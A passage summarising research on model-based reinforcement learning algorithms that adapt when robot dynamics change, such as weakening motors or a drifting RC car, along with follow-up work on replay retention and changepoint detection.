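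Iten and colleagues tested the algorithms on robots whose motors became weaker. In a pendulum task with Gaussian processes, the maximum force fell to half its original value from the tenth episode on. SOMBRL's regret then grew in proportion to the number of episodes, while both new algorithms adapted. With neural networks, all three methods did about equally well on a range of simulated robots until the motors began to weaken, after which SOMBRL accumulated much more regret than the other two.

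Another experiment used a real radio-controlled car that had to park by drifting. From episode 14, its maximum throttle was gradually reduced until the car could only park normally. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL completed the maneuver and SOMBRL didn't.

In the simulations, motor strength leveled off at a fixed minimum, so these tests don't show how the algorithms perform under unending drift. The reset periods needed tuning and ranged from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot.

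*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that forgetting old data helps when a change is permanent, but keeping it can help when the earlier dynamics return. A floor that is wet every morning is an example of returning dynamics.

The agent can also keep old data until it detects a change, and only then discard the data. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), the agent detects changes by monitoring its model's prediction error. This fits Khan and Šiljak's finding that prediction error rose after changes in the physics that ensemble disagreement did not detect.
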